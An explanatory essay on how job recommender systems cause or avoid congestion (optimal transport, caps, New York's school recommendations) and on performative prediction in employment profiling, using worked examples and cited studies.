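The share of job seekers who got advice doesn't explain the differences between the trials well. Half of users in Sweden and about two-thirds of job seekers in the French areas got advice, well above the share at which most of the Danish gains had faded. Congestion depends on how many extra people apply for the same job, and a system can reach two-thirds of job seekers without changing that number much.

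Le Barbanchon and colleagues think the variety of their recommendations is an important reason they found less congestion than the Danish researchers did. The Danish site drew on one short list per occupation, while in Sweden each person got their own list of vacancies. Kostøl asked how much more personal the Swedish system was, comparing its 128 "types" with about 300 occupations. This comparison understates how personal the system was, because it described each person with 128 numbers, which can distinguish far more than 128 kinds of people.

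The Swedish data also suggest that variety has limits. When the site recommended a vacancy to more people, the recommendation had a larger effect on clicks and applications, but not on hiring. Congestion would produce this pattern, although vacancies that reach many people may also be harder to get for other reasons. Bob Emploi personalized its advice to each user, and that variety didn't get them into work either.

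The best-supported explanation is that advice works better when it points to places where applicants are scarce. In Sweden, employment gains were concentrated among the least popular vacancies. Horton's suggestions worked best for employers who could expect few applicants. In France, applications in areas and occupations with better job prospects succeeded about 0.9% of the time, versus 0.6% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance.

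But moving people to a less crowded occupation can make their applications less likely to succeed. In the French trial, 0.75% of applications in a person's own occupation succeeded, compared with 0.5% in a neighbouring one. Some of this gap may arise because the model recommended a change mainly to people whose own occupations offered poor prospects. Still, an adviser that sends a warehouse worker into hospital work because hospitals are short of staff has to allow for hospitals preferring people with experience in the job. The difference between firms was larger. Applications to firms with above-average predicted hiring succeeded more than three times as often as applications to other firms, and job seekers seemed largely unaware of this.

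The remaining explanation is that the trials couldn't detect small spillovers. The French emails raised the share of people finding short-term work by 0.14 percentage points relative to the control group. If the treatment group's gain came entirely from the control group, which was half its size, the control group's share would have fallen by about 0.09 points, from roughly 15%. To detect this, the researchers would have to know what the share would have been without the emails to within a few hundredths of a point. Towns differ by much more than that for reasons unrelated to the trial. The trial therefore can't rule out that the estimated effect on employment was entirely displacement.

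A finding of little congestion after a weak response is therefore weak evidence about an adviser people follow closely. A typical Swedish vacancy had about 23 applicants, and the recommender added half an applicant. If a chat assistant that people trusted sent ten more to the same vacancy, and the employer still hired one person, each applicant's chance of being hired would fall by 30%. Whether assistants have that much influence is unknown, but the Swedish result doesn't rule out a loss of that size, because the recommender never sent nearly that many people.

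## Advice that takes account of other people's advice

A system that advises many people can limit congestion by considering what it tells everyone else when it advises each person. The Swedish recommender did this crudely by dropping the most-clicked vacancies. Researchers have developed more precise methods, and New York City's public schools tried one in 2025 with students applying to high school.

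### Why ranking jobs for one person at a time causes crowding

Most job recommenders treat each person separately, scoring every vacancy for that person and showing them the top few. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked out that the best score of this kind combines how much the person would like the job with how likely an application is to succeed. In the second of their two trials with the French employment service, 30,973 job seekers each saw ten vacancies. Two systems that learned from past applications drew about twice as many applications as one that matched vacancies to people's stated criteria.

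Bied and colleagues deliberately left out competition. They ranked vacancies independently for each person, and they point out that several people may then be recommended the same vacancy and lower one another's chances. *A Best-of-Both Approach to Improve Match Predictions and Reciprocal Recommendations* (Goda, Hayashi and Saito, 2024), which describes work for a Tokyo job-matching company, also sets congestion aside. Leaving out competition is reasonable in a small trial. The French job seekers applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so few of them can have competed with one another.

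On a larger scale, the score becomes inaccurate because it treats each person's chance of success as fixed, however many others apply. In the French trial, at most about 7% of applications to recommended vacancies led to a job. Suppose a system sends 50 people to one vacancy, scores each person's chance at 7%, and all of them apply. The scores add up to 3.5 expected hires for a single job, so most of them must be too high.

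*Designing labor market recommender systems* (Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of French records, gives an idea of how bad this could get. An algorithm picked the best vacancy for each of 60,299 job seekers from 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics in one region. Its picks covered fewer than 10% of the vacancies, and half of the job seekers shared their vacancy with at least 229 others. The median chance of being hired was 5.6% before the researchers counted rivals, and 0.01% or 0.1% afterwards (the paper's table and text disagree). The calculation assumes that everyone applies for the one job the algorithm picked, so it is close to a worst case.

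### Caps and optimal transport

The simplest remedy is to cap how many people the system may send to one opening. The cap should usually be higher than the number of positions, because most applications fail. If each applicant has a 5% chance, an employer with one vacancy needs about 14 applicants to have a 50% chance of hiring anyone.

A cap doesn't determine who should get the recommendations, and choosing the wrong people can waste them. Suppose three people are looking for work and three employers have one job each. The table gives each person's chance of getting each job if nobody else applies.

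| | Porter | Cleaner | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Beth | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Chen | 40% | 35% | 30% |

The porter job is the best option for all three, so a system that ranks jobs for each person separately advises them all to apply to the hospital. If the hospital considers the strongest candidate first, Amir has a 60% chance of being hired. Beth has a chance only if the hospital turns Amir down, so hers is 0.4 × 50% = 20%, and Chen's is 0.4 × 0.5 × 40% = 8%. The expected number of hires is 0.88, and nobody applies to the other two employers.

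Now suppose the system caps each job at one recommendation. There are six ways to pair the people with the jobs:

| Amir | Beth | Chen | Expected hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Cleaner | Driver | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.10 |
| Porter | Driver | Cleaner | 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.35 = 1.05 |
| Cleaner | Porter | Driver | 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.30 = **1.30** |
| Cleaner | Driver | Porter | 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1.00 |
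| Driver | Porter | Cleaner | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 1.05 |
| Driver | Cleaner | Porter | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

If the system serves people in the order they arrive and each takes the best job left, the total depends on luck. It is 1.10 if Amir comes first, then Beth, then Chen. If the order is reversed, it is 0.80, which is worse than having no cap.

Optimal transport avoids this by choosing all the pairings together. The name comes from the problem of moving goods between places at the lowest total cost; here, the method matches job seekers to jobs for the best total fit. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be person *i*'s chance of getting job *j*, and *γ*ᵢⱼ the share of person *i*'s recommendations that go to job *j*. The software chooses the shares that make the sum of all the *γ*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢⱼ as large as possible, provided that the shares add up to the same total for every person and the same total for every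 job. With three people and three jobs, the answer is the third row. Amir is the strongest candidate for porter, but the software recommends that job to Beth because she has little chance at the others and Amir is nearly as good a cleaner.

Nobody can check every possible matching of people to jobs in a real labour market, since even ten people and ten jobs can be matched in 3.6 million ways. Researchers therefore add a small reward for spreading each person's share over several jobs, which makes the problem easy enough to solve for tens of thousands of people. A tiny reward keeps the plan close to the best one, but as the reward grows, the plan spreads each person more evenly across all jobs, until it ignores fit.

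*Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to the finished scores of an ordinary recommender. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) built it into the training, so that the recommender learns to score jobs in a way that spreads people out. ReCon was tested on ten days of applications from the Flemish employment service and the recruitment site CareerBuilder. With some settings, it spread recommendations more evenly than the original recommender and predicted which jobs people later applied for about as well. But no job seeker saw any of these recommendations, and the test did not measure whether applicants were hired.

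### Varying advice among similar people

Optimal transport can still send similar people to the same job if the system shows each of them only the top job in their plan. The system can instead draw each person's recommendation at random, using the shares in their plan as probabilities. Alfonso Naya and colleagues tried both methods on their transport workers.

| Method | Median number of rivals | Median chance, ignoring rivals | Median chance, counting rivals | Chance at the bottom tenth, counting rivals |
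|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking | 229 | 5.6% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| Optimal transport, top job | 29 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Optimal transport, lottery | 3 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The lottery nearly removed the crowding, but it often sent people to jobs that suited them badly, so the typical person did better with the top job. People near the bottom did better with the lottery. A lottery restricted to jobs that suit a person almost equally well might combine both advantages, though the study didn't test one.

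Lotteries are practical because the system doesn't need to keep a record of what it has told anyone. In the earlier example of two occupations, the best result came when 200 of the 1,000 job seekers in the crowded occupation moved to the other. A system could come close to this by suggesting the move to each of them with a probability of 20%. The number who got the suggestion would almost always be between 160 and 240. The system would still need the right percentage, which would be 40% if half of the people ignored the advice.

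### New York's high school recommendations

Caps have been tested most fully in schools. Children in New York rank some of about 900 high school programmes, and a central algorithm gives each child one place based on their rankings and each programme's admission rules. Since the 2024-25 round, the city's website has shown applicants whether their chance at a programme is high (at least 99%), medium or low (under 1%).

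Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, worked with the city's school system to help children from middle schools that send few pupils to high-performing high schools. They planned to recommend strong programmes within 45 minutes of a child's home where the child had a high chance of a place. Before sending any recommendations, they used applications from 2024-25 to simulate the obvious approach of recommending every such programme to every eligible child, assuming that a given share of the children would rank one recommended programme first.

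At 20% take-up of the recommendations, only 70% of the applications that reached a recommended programme succeeded, although the city had put each child's chance at 99% or more. At 50% take-up, the figure was 45%. Among children with only one suitable programme nearby, 52% got in, compared with 91% of those with five or more. One school, Bronx Latin, was the only option for 1,304 children. Giving every child at a middle school the same list, as earlier campaigns in the city had done, was far worse. At 20% take-up, 41 of the 56 programmes rejected more than half of the children who had received the recommendation.

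To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues set a cap for each programme by trial and error on the old data:

1. Start with no effective limit, so that every eligible child can receive every recommendation.
2. Share out the recommendations within the caps. A child's first recommendation counts for more than a second, so the software reaches as many children as it can before giving anyone two.
3. Simulate how children would change their lists, and run the city's matching process on the new lists.
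4. Lower the cap of any programme that admits too few of the children with a high chance, and repeat until every programme passes.

Finding the caps for 56 programmes took about 24 hours. The table shows the simulated results at 20% take-up, when the researchers required programmes to admit at least 80% of children with a high chance.

| | Recommendations | Children who got at least one | Success rate | Children who got a recommended place |
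|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, with recommendations spread over more children | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

Caps did more to prevent rejections than to place more children. At 50% take-up, the approach without caps placed slightly more children than the best capped version (2,589 versus 2,515), but it also led to far more rejections.

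In autumn 2025, the researchers ran a trial with real applicants. They cut the list to 15 programmes and set the caps so that at least 95% of children with a high chance of admission should get in even if 40% of families followed the advice. They chose at random which middle schools would take part, and emailed the parents of 444 children. They also ran the same software on the 822 children in the control group, who received no recommendations, to find out what it would have recommended.

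In the treatment group, 16.4% of children ranked at least one programme recommended to them. In the control group, 10.5% ranked at least one that they would have been recommended. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The share who got a place at such a programme was 5.6% in the treatment group and 3.3% in the control group. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because one that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

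No recommended programme rejected a child in the treatment group, but this is weak evidence that the caps worked. It rests on only 25 children, because the others who ranked a recommended programme got into one they preferred. If programmes rejected 10% of such children on average, 25 acceptances in a row would happen about 7% of the time. In the control group, programmes rejected one child out of 28. More importantly, 444 families were too few to cause much crowding, with or without caps. The trial shows that families respond to the emails, but the evidence that caps prevent crowding comes from the simulations.

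### What could go wrong with the caps

The caps depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which reproduced 98.2% of the 2024-25 placements but only 88.6% of those a year later. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the drop came from changes in the number of places and gaps in the data on pupils from poor families. When they recalculated the caps with the new year's applications, four of the 15 fell to zero, because those programmes could no longer admit 95% of children with a high chance even if nobody received a recommendation. The average cap had been 144, and caps typically rose or fell by 48. Part of that change reflects missing data rather than new behaviour.

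The method also assumes that every child is equally likely to follow a recommendation and that children who don't get one make the same choices they would have made anyway. The trial results weakly suggest that the second assumption is wrong. At schools where only half of the eligible children received emails, the other half were about 8 percentage points more likely to rank the programmes they would have been recommended than children at schools with no emails. Families may have talked to one another, although Chiang and colleagues warn that the schools may simply have differed. If advice does spread by word of mouth, capping the number of recommendations limits demand for a programme less than it appears to.

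Some children gained places that others would otherwise have had. In the simulation, the average acceptance rate for children with a medium chance fell from 64% to 49% at the programmes concerned. About 76% of the children who lost a place were poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price school meals, compared with 86% of those who gained one, so those who lost places were only slightly better off. Advice can also help only some of the eligible children. Even if all 4,982 followed the recommendations, the 15 programmes could safely take 873, which is far more than the 42 who got in that year but leaves out more than four-fifths.

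### How jobs differ from school places

New York's method relies on facts that nobody has about a labour market. The city knew how many places each programme offered and how it ranked applicants, and all families applied by the same deadline, whereas employers advertise and fill jobs every day. A hiring manager's judgement is also much harder to simulate than a published admission rule. The school simulator lost almost ten points of accuracy in a year, and a simulator of hiring would probably do worse.

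Crowding also does more harm to job seekers than to children choosing schools. A child who ranks an over-subscribed programme first loses nothing, because the algorithm moves on to the next choice on the list. Someone who applies for a crowded job gives up an evening and may end up with no job at all, whereas New York finds every child a school place. The French figures suggest that even a well-chosen vacancy may offer only a 5% chance, so a job recommender can't tell people they are nearly certain to succeed, the kind of promise that New York's caps protect for children.

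But spreading people out may do more good in a labour market than in New York's school system, where good places were scarce and one child's gain was often another's loss. Job seekers who move away from a crowded vacancy may fill one that would have stayed empty, though the La Bonne Boîte emails redirected too few applications to show whether this happens. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), which reports a field experiment on a platform for short one-off jobs, argues that a recommender in such a market determines who gets which work and should be designed with that in mind.

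### Is it fair to recommend someone's second-best option?

Alfonso Naya and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires "an apparent sacrifice from each individual". For many people, this is not a real sacrifice. In the worked example, Chen's best match was the porter's job, but his chance of getting it was 8% once the others applied. He has a 30% chance of getting a driving job, so suggesting that is better advice for him.

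The plan asks Amir to make a real sacrifice. He gives up a 60% chance as a porter for a 50% chance at another job, because this raises Beth's chance from 20% to 50%. Amir would expect a careers adviser to act for him. Advisers do sometimes weigh other people's interests, and a careers teacher with thirty pupils and one apprenticeship doesn't send all thirty to apply. But a good teacher would tell them there was only one place, and she wouldn't tell the strongest candidate that something else suited him better unless she believed it.

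This suggests that a system can honestly put the cleaner's job first on Amir's list, as long as it doesn't say that the job is his best chance. New York's emails were honest in this way. They truthfully told families that certain programmes were strong, close and likely to admit their child, and any family could look up its chances elsewhere on the city's website. The caps affected which programmes the city drew attention to, but hid nothing. This is harder with a chat assistant, because Amir can ask it directly which job he is most likely to get, and the only honest answer is the porter's job.

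The system could disclose that it varies its suggestions so that similar people don't all apply for the same jobs. That would remove the deceit, but Amir would have good reason to ask for the unvaried list, and if everyone did so, the crowding would return.

Disclosing the odds, including the effect of other applicants, would be better. Suppose all three people know these odds and choose for themselves. Amir applies to be a porter, with a 60% chance. Beth does too, because her 20% chance there is no worse than she could get elsewhere. Chen applies for the cleaner's job and has a 35% chance. None of them could do better by switching. The expected number of hires is 1.15, compared with 0.88 under separate rankings and 1.30 under optimal transport. In this example, disclosing the odds achieves almost two-thirds of the possible gain, and getting the rest would require Amir to give way to Beth.

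Real job seekers would probably respond in the same direction, since people in the Facebook trials moved towards vacancies with fewer applicants when they could see the numbers. So an adviser should start by giving people an honest estimate of their chances. A public service that answers to voters can reasonably go further and share out scarce openings, as New York did, provided that it explains the rule. But Amir chose his private assistant to help him, so it should steer him away from an opening for other applicants' benefit only if it openly asks him first.

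With a lottery, two people with identical CVs can get different advice. This is fair if the options are about equally good, but otherwise the person who draws the worse one has a legitimate complaint. A lottery also makes it harder to check a system for bias, because an auditor can no longer treat every difference in advice between two similar people as suspicious and has to compare averages over many answers.

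### What a chat assistant could do

A chat assistant can easily ask about the user's circumstances. *Constraint-Aware Conversational Job Recommendation in Code-Mixed Low-Resource Settings* (2026) lists pay, location and working hours among the requirements a job recommendation must meet, and a user can state all of these in a sentence. But spreading users across jobs also depends on the number of openings and on what the assistant has told everyone else.

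An assistant that can search the web can look up vacancy counts like those on the Danish site, and one connected to a government job board could do so more reliably. The company that runs the assistant could also use a classifier, like the one Anthropic used to find careers conversations, to count how often the assistant recommends each occupation in each region without keeping anyone's name. No provider is known to do this for careers advice. Even a complete count would miss advice from rival assistants and job boards, whereas New York's school system ran the whole market.

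Timing is another obstacle. New York's software sent its recommendations in two batches, and Chiang and colleagues leave real-time advice for later research. People consult a chat assistant one at a time, as in the example where Chen arrived first and the cap did more harm than good. A lottery avoids this problem because it doesn't matter who asks first. Chat assistants already vary their answers a little because they choose their words partly at random, but this variation would be useful only if it depended on the number of openings, the number of people asking and the share who act on the answer. That share is the least certain of the three because surveys and experiments produce widely different estimates of it.

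All of this is more feasible for vacancies than for careers. A cap on recommendations for a three-year degree would need a forecast of how many graduates employers will want when the student finishes, and of how many other people will have chosen the same course by then. The assistant's best option in such cases is probably to tell the user that it may be giving many people the same suggestion, that it can't see how many of them will follow it, and that an occupation with plenty of openings today may be crowded in a few years. It can also offer several good options without ranking them, so that differences in taste lead some users to choose different occupations.

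## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction about someone's career can affect that career. If an employment service predicts that a man will be out of work for a year and so offers him no training, the prediction may be part of the reason he is still out of work a year later. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when its use changes the outcome it predicts.

Some performative predictions come true because people act on them, as with the man who got no training. Others fail for the same reason. If a ministry forecasts a shortage of engineers, enough students may choose engineering to create a surplus when they graduate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

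### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues began the formal study of these predictions in 2020, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source, called a distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, then *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on its predictions. The model's average error in use, its performative risk, is

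PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Here *z* is one person's record, ℓ measures how wrong the model is about that person, and E is the average. The model's settings, *θ*, appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and what happens to people.

A model is stable if it is the best model for the data it causes, so retraining on that data gives the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, allowing for the different data each model would cause.

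These can be very different, as an invented example shows. An employment service gives everyone in a town the same score, which is their predicted chance of finding work within six months. Caseworkers try harder when the score is higher, so the share who find work is 20% plus half of the score. Before the service used scores, 50% found work, so the first model predicts 50%. Once caseworkers act on that score, 45% find work. The retrained model predicts 45%, and 42.5% find work. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 40%. The model that predicts 40% is stable because 40% then find work.

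A model's error is the average squared difference between its prediction for each person and the outcome, counted as 1 if they found work and 0 if they didn't. The stable model's error is 0.24. If the service predicted 0% for everyone, 20% would still find work, and the error would be only 0.20. By this measure the optimal model predicts failure for the whole town, because outcomes are easier to predict when 80% of people fail. "Optimal" refers only to the accuracy of the predictions, not to whether people are better off.

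A prediction can also come true without being good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause, in every group of people, while the model's performative risk (its average error on those outcomes) is the highest possible. Suppose the share of people who find work always equals the score the model gives them. Every prediction then comes true, but a prediction of 50% has the largest error because it leaves each person's outcome most uncertain.

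Retraining doesn't always settle, but earlier theory showed that it does when the model has little influence on outcomes. In the example, an error of one point in the score moves the result by half a point, so errors shrink with each round. If the same error moved the result by two points, errors would grow. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong, as long as an outside factor, however weak, also affects outcomes and the training method keeps the model's settings from growing too large. For job seekers, that factor might be the number of local vacancies.

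### How a low score comes true

Suppose Eva, who is 52, loses her warehouse job and registers with an employment service that has enough places on a training course for half of its job seekers. People with records like Eva's have a 30% chance of finding work within six months without the course and a 50% chance with it. For everyone else, the chances are 40% and 60%. The two groups are the same size. These numbers are invented.

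Until now, caseworkers have offered the course to half of each group, so 40% of Eva's group and 50% of the others found work. A model trained on those records gives Eva a score of 40%. The service then decides to focus on people with good prospects. For each point a group's score is below the average of 45%, the service offers the course to four percentage points fewer of that group's members and gives those places to the other group.

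1. Eva's score is 5 points below the average, so only 30% of her group get an offer. She doesn't.
2. After six months she is still out of work, like 64% of her group.
3. The service adds these records to its data and retrains the model, which now scores people like Eva at 36%.
4. When the next person like Eva registers, only 14% of the group get an offer.

The table follows Eva's group for three rounds. It also shows what would happen if the service instead offered more places to the group with the lower score.

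| Round | Low scorers get less: score | Offered the course | Found work | Low scorers get more: score | Offered the course | Found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 36% | 40% | 70% | 44% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% | 33% | 44% | 54% | 41% |
| 3 | 33% | 1% | 30% | 41% | 67% | 43% |

If low scorers get fewer places, 60% of the other group find work by the third round, and the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 30. From then on, Eva's group gets no places, and the model correctly predicts that 30% of its members will find work. The predictions are now stable, although the service's decisions caused two-thirds of the gap.

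If low scorers get more, the gap falls to 2 points in the first round. It then widens to 8 points. Because the help worked, the retrained model predicts that Eva's group will do nearly as well as the others, and the service takes many of the places away again. By the third round the gap is back to 3. To avoid this swing, the service would have to predict how people would do without help, which is difficult when the records come from people who got some.

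In every round, 45% of all job seekers find work whichever rule the service uses, because the course helps everyone equally. In this example, the rule affects only who finds work.

The strength of the loop is how much the score changes the help people get, multiplied by how much that help changes their chances. Here that is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the course raised people's chances by 5 points instead of 20, the strength would be 0.2 and the gap would never grow beyond 12.5 points. The loop also needs caseworkers who follow the score, so services whose programmes do little, or whose staff ignore the model, are fairly safe from this problem.

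The example leaves out that Eva's long spell out of work is now on her record, which could make the loop worse for her. If she loses another job, the model may score her below former colleagues who were luckier the first time.

### Why good accuracy can hide harm

A common check can make a harmful loop look like an improvement. It takes random pairs of people, one who found work and one who didn't, and measures how often the person who found work has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 50%. In Eva's town, the model got 55% before the service acted on its scores. It got 65% after three rounds of giving low scorers less, and 52% after three rounds of giving them more. A manager who judged the model by this figure would keep the harmful rule and abandon the helpful one.

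Medical researchers have proved that this can happen in general. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy. It treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people who would benefit most. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups and makes the model appear to work well.

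The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors used to treat everyone alike and a model now divides patients into two groups. If the treatment never hurts anyone, and doctors give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's ranking accuracy cannot fall. If doctors instead treat the high-risk patients and the treatment works, accuracy falls because those patients do better, which is what doctors should want.

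A second kind of check, calibration, tests whether predictions match outcomes, for example whether 40% of the people with a score of 40% find work. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that passes this check both before and after doctors start using it is useless for making decisions, because it has changed nothing. In Eva's group, the first model predicted that 40% would find work. When low scorers got less help, 36% did, and when they got more, 44% did. An employment service could therefore learn from whether its low scorers do worse or better than predicted.

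The service has to compare its predictions with the results before it retrains, because retraining fits the model to the new results and removes the gap between them. A recession could also make low scorers do worse than predicted. To rule out that explanation, the service needs to compare them with similar people whose help did not depend on the score.

Such people are hard to find because everyone with Eva's record gets the same score, so the data contain nobody like her with a high one. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, like giving a drug, because the prediction affects the outcome. The service could create the missing comparison by hiding the score from caseworkers for a few randomly chosen job seekers. If the service uses a cut-off, it could also compare people just above and just below the cut-off, who are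 almost alike but get different help.

### Simulations of profiling

Without such comparisons, researchers have simulated what profiling might do. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to Eva's example because it retrains its model on its own results. It was inspired by Austria's system but uses synthetic job seekers.

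Each simulated person has two skills. Employers see both, but the employment service sees only one. The hidden skill is lower on average in one of two equal-sized groups. The service predicts who will find work quickly, using the visible skill and, in one version of the model, the person's group. It then gives help that raises both skills. People with low predicted prospects get help for longer but can't look for work while they receive it. After each step, the service adds the people who found jobs to its records and refits the model.

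Scher and colleagues tried four policies: the same help for all, help only for low scorers, help only for high scorers, and help that was half as effective for people whom the model wrongly scored low. They ran each policy in a fair labour market and in one biased against the disadvantaged group.

The results depended more on whether the model used people's group than on who got the help. When the model ignored the group, the skill gap between the groups barely changed, with one exception. When the model used it, the gap shrank under all four policies but never closed, and it shrank least when only high scorers got help. But using the group also meant that, in the fair market, 10% to 20% of the people the model scored low had good prospects and would have scored high if they had belonged to the other group. In the biased market, the share was about twice as large.

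The exception was helping only high scorers in the biased market, where the gap narrowed even though the model did not use people's group. Scher and colleagues measured the gap only among people still looking for work, and the most skilled members of the advantaged group had found jobs and left, which lowered their group's average. Real employment services could also mistake a gap that narrows this way for progress, because they hold better records of their current clients than of people who have left.

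In the simulation, targeting help at people with good prospects does not widen the gap, but two of the simulation's assumptions make a harmful loop less likely. There are enough jobs for everyone with enough skill, so helping one person never takes a job from another. Employers also ignore how long someone has been out of work, so a long spell of unemployment harms Eva only through the time she loses. Scher and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

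Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, used data on real people but simulated only one round. Their data cover 64,296 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, half of whom they used for the simulation. In the records, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. They estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk of long-term unemployment. On average, the two best programmes lowered the estimated risk by about 11 points, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.

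They then compared two ways of filling places. One, modelled on Flanders, starts with the people at highest risk. The other, modelled on Austria's plan, starts with the middle group and puts people with very good or very bad prospects last. The table shows the results assuming that each person gets the most effective programme that still has a free place.

| | Long-term unemployed, existing places | Gap between women and men | Long-term unemployed, five times the places | Gap between women and men |
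|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 38.6% | 3.2 points | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Middle group first | 38.6% | 3.4 points | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

The usual argument for passing over the people with the worst prospects is that helping them is inefficient, but Zezulka and Genin found that passing them over brought no gain in efficiency. The order in which people were given places also mattered much less than the number of places or the choice of programme. Giving people a programme that suited them, rather than a random one, cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with the existing number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many.

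They also adjusted the scores to pass a common fairness test, which requires the model to identify the same share of the women and the men who really are at risk. When the existing places went to the highest-risk people first, this adjustment widened the gap to 4.1 points, because it lowered women's scores, which gave them fewer places on the good programmes.

These results don't account for feedback. Zezulka and Genin assume that the policy doesn't change who registers as unemployed, though they note that this is strictly false, because some of the people a programme affects will lose their jobs again later. They also assume that a programme works equally well however many people take it. The crowding in the Danish trial gives reason to doubt this, especially for the figures that assume five times as many places.

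### How much a prediction adds

The harm or good a score can do also depends on how much better it is than no score. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measured this with the records of 274,515 German job seekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and they counted how many of these the model would pick out for extra attention.

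The model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for predictions of this kind, but it was still useful. If the service could give extra attention to 25% of job seekers, it would reach 56% of the people heading for a year or more without work by using the model, compared with 25% by picking at random. To reach three-quarters of them, it would have to give extra attention to about 40% of all job seekers.

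Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then asked whether a service should spend its next euro on a better model or on more caseworkers. They proved, for a simplified statistical model, that adding capacity usually finds more people than a similar improvement in accuracy, except when the predictions explain almost nothing or almost everything. Results from the German records were broadly consistent with this. A much simpler model, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk. But caseworkers must be paid every year, so cost could still make the better model the better choice.

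Their measure counts the people the service finds but doesn't show whether its help did any good. It also assumes that extra attention never hurts anyone, which is reasonable for a conversation with a caseworker but less reasonable for the Swiss programmes that made things worse. The analysis again leaves out feedback, but extra capacity would probably weaken a harmful loop too, because when a service can help more people, fewer go without help due to a score.

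*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) considers the same choice for German profiling. It adds that employment services already have large datasets, so better predictions require richer information about each person rather than data on more people. Richer information would also let a model distinguish Eva from other warehouse workers her age.

### The missing field evidence

No field study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a profiling loop through a real employment service. Theory is ahead of fieldwork: *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on performative prediction, and *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) cites studies of profiling in Austria and Germany. There has also been little discussion of the ethics. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025), Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen complain that researchers on algorithmic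 fairness have paid the subject little attention.

The nearest recent evidence covers a single link in the loop. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which job seekers answered questions about their prospects and then received support tailored to their answers. Among people whose beliefs were accurate or favourable, suggesting occupations raised applications to posted vacancies by 11% and to the suggested occupations by 21%. Pessimistic job seekers mostly ignored the suggestions, yet the support still improved their prospects of finding work. So sorting people and helping them accordingly can change their outcomes, and therefore what the next model would learn. But the trial didn't retrain a model on the results, and the sorting was meant to help everyone.

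A loop through a whole service would be slow to observe. Researchers have to wait a year to learn who became long-term unemployed, and longer for complete records. A model in use in 2015 that had learnt from people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011, as in the German study, would be about four years behind. At that pace, Eva's three rounds would take more than a decade, and the economy, the law and the training courses would change in that time too. The lack of field evidence is therefore only weak evidence that such loops don't exist. The simulations suggest that they would be weaker than in the invented example, because the best Swiss programmes were about half as effective as Eva's course and none of the policies tested made the skill gap much worse.

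### Shortages that end themselves

Self-defeating predictions have a longer research record, because economists have studied booms and busts in graduate occupations since the 1970s. The classic explanation is the cobweb model, in which students choose a course based on current salaries but graduate years later, along with the many others who made the same choice.

Suppose an occupation can take 1,000 engineering graduates a year at a starting salary of $60,000. Every 50 graduates fewer or more than that raise or lower the salary by $1,000, and every $1,000 on the salary attracts 40 more students to a four-year degree. One year only 500 people graduate. (The numbers are again invented.)

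| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | New students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | $70,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 1,400 | $52,000 | 680 |
| 8 | 680 | $66,400 | 1,256 |
| 12 | 1,256 | $54,880 | 795 |

If a ministry forecast in year 0 that the shortage would last, the forecast would be wrong by year 4, and even more wrong if students believed it. The swings in the table get smaller over time, but students who enrol in year 0 because the salary is $70,000 find that it is $52,000 when they graduate.

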